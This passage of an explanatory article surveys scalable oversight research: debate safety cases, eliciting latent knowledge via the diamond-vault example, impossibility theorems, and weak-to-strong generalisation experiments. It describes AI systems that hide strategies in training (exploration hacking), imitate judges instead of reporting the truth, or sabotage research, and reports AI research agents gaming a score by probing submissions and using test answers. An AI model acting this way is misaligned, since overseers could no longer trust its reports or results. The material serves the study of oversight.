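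But an honest Alice could be in the same position. Suppose the program has no fault, and the right estimate of the chance that each group is safe is 99.99 per cent. The chance that all are safe would then be about 90 per cent instead of 37. The conclusion depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate, which neither debater can demonstrate.

The method therefore assumes *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer. A claim that at least 900 of the 1,000 groups are safe would meet this assumption, because lowering every estimate by 0.1 percentage points reduces the expected number of safe groups by only one. Buhl and colleagues say that the protocol returns no answer if a question fails the assumption. This avoids a false answer, but the method has little value if most of the questions people care about fail. A claim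 that a system contains no dangerous fault is unstable when Alice divides it this way, so she would have to find a different argument for it.

### What a claim of honesty would require

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

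1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small during use, because the developer keeps training the system on debates about its work.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the system avoids certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use an effective counter-argument that it prefers people not to know about. This is called *exploration hacking*, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. Among other things, they propose training one debater further against a fixed copy of the other. If the fixed copy's reward does not fall much, this is evidence that the copy was not holding back.

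The second claim requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments do not win. It also requires human judgements that reward correct answers reliably enough, because debate reduces what the judge has to decide but still depends on her deciding it correctly. The sketch therefore excludes questions about values and covers only research questions on which its authors expect people to have less systematic bias.

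For the fourth claim, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back only a report. The developer resets the data centre regularly. If 1 per cent of the agent's decisions are bad, 2,000 decisions include about 20 bad ones, and the developer has to show that no set of 20 decisions could do serious damage. That may be possible for an isolated research agent. An agent defending a hospital's network could do irreversible harm with one decision, so the same error rate would not be acceptable there.

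Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They see the sketch as a list of the problems researchers would have to solve first.

### The gap in ability and use in practice

If debate works only when the judge is nearly as capable as the debaters, it will fail when developers need it most. According to Overman and Bayati, Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how the probability that oversight succeeds depends on the capability gap between the overseer and a possibly misaligned model.

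Other experiments suggest that the effect of the gap between debaters and judge depends on the kind of gap. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic has to be better than the judge to be useful, but a judge far below the debaters may not be able to follow them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative method did better by 6.3 per cent on average with the weakest judge, while debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent with two stronger judges. The advisers were the same each time, so the difference came from the judge. A risk of the collaborative method is that two advisers who share a false belief would have no disagreement to work through.

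There is no public evidence that companies use debate to train the systems they sell. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Companies publish little about their training, so undocumented use is possible. In the DeepMind experiment, the company trained a capable model this way for research, on mathematics problems whose answers it already had.

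## Training on what people can judge and relying on generalisation

Debate and critiques still depend on a judge who can reach the right verdict with help. Another approach is to train the system only on cases that people can judge reliably, and to count on it to behave equally well in the rest.

Suppose investigators have established what happened in 1,000 suspected intrusions on a company's network. Using their findings as the correct answers, a developer trains a system to read the logs and answer the question "Is an intruder on server 2?" until it gets all 1,000 right. The system could have learned to report whether an intruder is there or to predict what an investigator would conclude, since both rules fit all 1,000 examples. Then an intruder uses a technique that no investigator has heard of, and the system's internal calculations detect the intruder. The system will answer "yes" if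 it has learned the first rule and "no" if it has learned the second.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known account of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and motors. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. Part of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted images people would approve of.

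The search might find a sequence of actions that lets a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake. The predicted images would look fine, but predicting them correctly requires working out that the fake will be there, so the predictor's calculations contain the fact the owner needs. Christiano and colleagues call such facts *latent knowledge*, and the problem of training a system to report them *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

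*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* starts by proposing a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on situations they fully understand, for example because a weak AI system was running the vault and its attempts at tampering were obvious.

This training could produce a *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the predicted images to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

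| What happens | What the camera shows | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and holds up a photograph of it | A photograph and some fingers | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | None | No | Yes |

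The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people can't give a reliable label. A person who labelled that case anyway would mistake the fake for the diamond and write "yes", which would push training towards the simulator.

Training reduces the reporter's errors on the labels. If every label is correct, a perfect direct translator and a perfect simulator of the people who wrote the labels both make no errors, so the labels give no reason to prefer either one. If 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, the translator disagrees with those 10 while the simulator agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

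### An operator who tries to fool the judge

Christiano and colleagues explore solutions through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it would fail. In one of the builder's proposals, a trusted operator runs the vault and tries to fool everyone else. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and believes the diamond is safe. The operator knows the diamond is gone and labels the case correctly. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, so training moves away from that reporter.

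The breaker responds with a better simulator, which imitates a very thorough person who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This simulator answers correctly about everything the operator can devise. But it still fails if the vault's AI system exploits a fact of physics that no person knows, because checking for known weaknesses would not reveal the exploit.

The builder can then bring in AI helpers, such as those in debate or iterated amplification, to teach the operator more physics. The breaker replies that even if the helpers are completely honest, turning the predictor's knowledge into explanations might take far more computation than the predictor needed to learn it, which it did by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions came out right. For example, a network that predicts how a protein folds may take much less computation to train than one that can explain why it folds that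 way. The operator would then still not understand some of what the predictor has learned, and a simulator of the operator, even after all this teaching, would still fit every label.

Giving the judge extra sensors has a similar problem. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers adding cameras or microphones whose readings the predictor does not have to predict. These would improve her labels, but the simulator could learn to predict their readings too, and then work out what she would conclude from all the sensors.

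### Looking at how the reporter calculates

Since both reporters can fit the same labels, Christiano and colleagues also looked for differences in how they reach their answers. Training could penalise a reporter for the computation it uses, which might favour the direct translator. A direct translator can look up whether the diamond is there in the predictor's finished calculations, while a simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video.

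The advantage can reverse when the predictor is very large. Suppose that simulating a person takes a million steps, whatever the size of the predictor. If the predictor tracks 10¹³ quantities, and the diamond's location depends on one in a million of them, the translator has to examine ten million, so the penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training cases might make simulating a person require more computation too.

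The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later proposed a method that needs no reporter. Researchers would start with cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault, and find the reason, within the predictor's calculations, why it predicts images of a diamond. They would then check whether the same reason applies in each new case. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the frames still match, but the reason is now that the thief copied the diamond's appearance, rather than that the diamond stayed still. The Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate definition of such a reason, and it thought there was a good chance that finding the reasons would be impossible.

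The breaker wins this game by describing a failure that could happen, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they want methods that keep working no matter how capable AI systems become. They also say that even some of the simplest approaches remain largely unexplored and could be useful in practice, so the counterexamples are not predictions about any particular model.

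### What correct feedback can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems using *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams have a node for each fact about the environment, each decision and the reward, with arrows showing what influences what. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides. In the diagram for the vault, an arrow runs from the diamond's location to the camera image. No arrow runs directly from the location to the reward, because the judge who gives the reward can't see where the diamond is.

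The paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. An answer y to a question about some fact Y is *honest* if the agent considers it at least as probable as any alternative y′:

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

where P is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. If the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the diamond has gone, the honest answer is "gone", even if the diamond is still there.

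One theorem shows that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has the information to work out the answer is truthful if and only if it is honest. Under these conditions, a judge who rewards correct answers also rewards honesty, even though she can't see what the agent believes.

Two further theorems concern a judge who can be wrong. They apply to *robustly capable* agents, which earn the highest possible reward no matter how conditions change.

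- If the judge makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every robustly capable agent simulates the judge.
- If the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among robustly capable agents may produce a simulator of the judge instead of an honest agent.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second result with the example of an engineer who labels programs as correct or faulty. All her labels are right, but later programs contain faults too subtle for her to find. An agent that learned to recognise correct programs rejects these later programs, while one that learned to predict her verdicts accepts them.

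The second result shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Networks learn some rules more easily than others, so actual training is probably biased, either for or against honesty. The impossibility result applies only to methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internal calculations.

The mathematics also assumes that the agent and the people asking the questions divide the world into the same set of facts. A predictor that models the vault atom by atom might have nothing that corresponds to "the diamond". Friedl and colleagues point out that it may then be hard even to define an honest answer. They don't offer a solution to ELK, but hope others will test proposals against their framework.

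### Weak supervisors and strong students

Experiments can show which way real networks tend to generalise. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human judge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure in three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes.
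3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling on its performance.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right and the ceiling is 90 per cent. A student that gets 75 per cent right has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, and one that gets 84 per cent right has a PGR of 0.8. EleutherAI, a research group, notes that a student that imitates its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0. Such a student corresponds to the human simulator.

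In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was a model of GPT-2's level. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, which helped it to keep answers that the supervisor's labels contradicted. The paper describes this result as close to GPT-3.5's level, and says that GPT-4 generalised correctly even to hard problems on which the small model had failed.

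The results were particularly poor for ChatGPT's reward models, which matters for RLHF because the reward model is used in place of human judgement. No method worked consistently in every setting. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them.

A student can do better than the supervisor whose answers it learns from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student with 60 per cent accuracy could reach 75 per cent by learning from a supervisor with 70 per cent, and proposes *complementary knowledge* as an explanation, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both models can answer 45, only the supervisor can answer 25, only the student can answer 15, and neither can answer the other 15. If the student keeps the shared 45 and 10 of its own 15, and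 learns 20 of the supervisor's 25, it reaches 75 per cent.

People who supervise a more capable system hope that it will keep its own correct answers in the same way. But experiments that use a small model in place of a person may make this look more likely than it is. A large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it may predict people's mistakes better than it predicts a small model's. If so, it would learn to simulate a human judge more easily than it learns to simulate GPT-2.

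### AI agents look for better methods

In 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to work on the same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The student was an open model with 4 billion parameters, and its supervisor had half a billion. The main task, predicting which of two chat replies was better, resembled the reward modelling that had gone poorly in 2023.

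Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent within five days, working 800 hours between them at a cost of about $18,000. When the researchers did not give each agent a different direction to explore, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and so made much less progress.

The researchers then tried the agents' methods in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in judging answers to mathematics problems and 47 per cent in judging code. The next best recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made the results worse for code. When the researchers used one of the agents' successful methods with the company's production training system, Claude Sonnet 4 improved by only half a point, which could easily be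 chance. They suspect that a better way of extracting the model's own preferences would have helped.

The coding task also tests *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a model trains on easy problems and is then tested on harder ones. The student learned to judge programs for easy and medium problems, and the test included problems from medium-hard to very hard. The 47 per cent is an overall result, so it doesn't show how much of the student's skill carried over to the harder problems.

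### Doubts about the score

The agents also found ways to raise their PGR that did not involve learning from a weak supervisor. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each submission received a score. Agents changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure of. On the coding task, agents ran the programs on tests to see which ones worked. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it.

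Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Nobody on the team had predicted them, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Even without deliberate cheating, repeated scoring on the same test questions favours methods that happen to suit those questions, so the results on new tasks are better evidence than the 97 per cent figure.

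PGR has weaknesses even when no one is cheating. If the supervisor scores 70 per cent and the ceiling is 72 per cent, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5. PGR is also based on average performance, so a student can recover 90 per cent of the gap and still copy the supervisor's most convincing mistakes. In network monitoring, those mistakes could include missing the intrusions that matter most.

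Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may eventually design such measures as well as optimise them. A flaw in the measure would then affect all the research that relied on it, and people might find it harder to spot than a flaw in a measure they had designed themselves.

### Getting answers without labels

If a model already has the relevant knowledge, a developer may be able to find it with few or no labels by looking for answers that are consistent with one another. One of the four methods that the human researchers tuned was designed to work without labels. The agents developed this idea into a method that recovered 93 per cent of the gap on the chat task.

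The strong model processes each pair of replies, A and B, in both orders. "A is better" and "B is better" can't both be true, so the method uses a probe to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives the two statements opposite answers. This sorts the statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. The method treats as true the group that agrees with the weak supervisor's judgements more often than not, so for this step the supervisor only has to be right more than half the time.

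The method trains the student on the examples where the probe and the supervisor support each other, then adjusts it further without labels. It makes many small random changes to the student and favours those that increase

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the probability that the student gives to A being better when A comes first, and q is the probability that it gives to B being better when B comes first. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that favours whichever reply comes first, with both p and q at 0.9, gets only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A student that always answers 0.5 gets 0.

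Consistency rules out some bad answers, but it doesn't separate the truth from what a judge would believe. A judge who wrongly prefers reply A will usually prefer it whichever reply she sees first, so a simulation of her is consistent too. Christiano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the vault. They considered penalising a reporter for suspicious patterns across its answers, and the breaker replied that a bad reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent.

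Researchers can test such methods on models trained to keep a secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, 2025) provides a public set of these models. Techniques that read a model's internal activity helped an AI auditor discover the secrets, but they worked less well than having the model continue from an opening the auditor chose.

A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence about what it knows. Bowkis and colleagues say that current models often reveal bad intentions in their reasoning, but a model can also have knowledge that it never writes down. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a training method that penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions, though this can reveal only what the model can put into words.

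### How would anyone know that it worked?

All these experiments compare the student's answers with correct ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that developers can't do this for the tasks that concern them most. They distinguish the *true task*, which a developer cares about, from the *training proxy*, an easier task used for training. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look alike, and success at the proxy may require a detailed understanding of how models behave. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, a system could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Nobody can measure how well skill at the proxy carries over to the true task without evaluating the true task.

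Some people expect that training on a growing range of tasks with automatic checks will eventually carry over to tasks without them. They can point out that models already write well, although no program can check whether writing is good. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably and give useful feedback, so models may have learned to write well from that feedback. The example is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which human feedback is systematically wrong.

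One reply to the objection is to develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict how a system will behave on the true task. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* takes a step towards this by treating the problem as *transfer learning*, in which a model applies to one task what it learned from another. It proves that weak feedback can train a stronger model by drawing out knowledge the model already has. A developer can't use this proof to determine whether that has happened in a particular network. A more detailed theory could make such predictions, and researchers could test them on tasks with known answers, but they would still have to assume that the theory holds where they can't test it.

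The alternative is to evaluate the true task better, for example with the assisted judging used in debate. This can take more time and money per answer than training would allow, because the developer only has to check a sample. Suppose judges with AI help examine 300 randomly chosen answers from a system and find no errors. If the system were wrong 1 per cent of the time and the judges caught every error, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If the judges catch only half of the errors, the limit rises to about 2 per cent. But the sample sets no limit on the rate of errors that the judges never catch, and a system that simulates its judges would make exactly that kind of error.

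Better measurement also lets researchers work on the failures directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the best methods found by AI agents significantly reduced ten problems, including deception and flattery. Chen et al. chose problems that public tests can already measure, so the result doesn't extend to failures that have no good test.

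Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing a model on research that people completed after its training data ends. The researchers know how the work turned out, and the model can't have read the answer. But people managed to solve these problems, so success on them is weaker evidence about questions that people can't yet answer.
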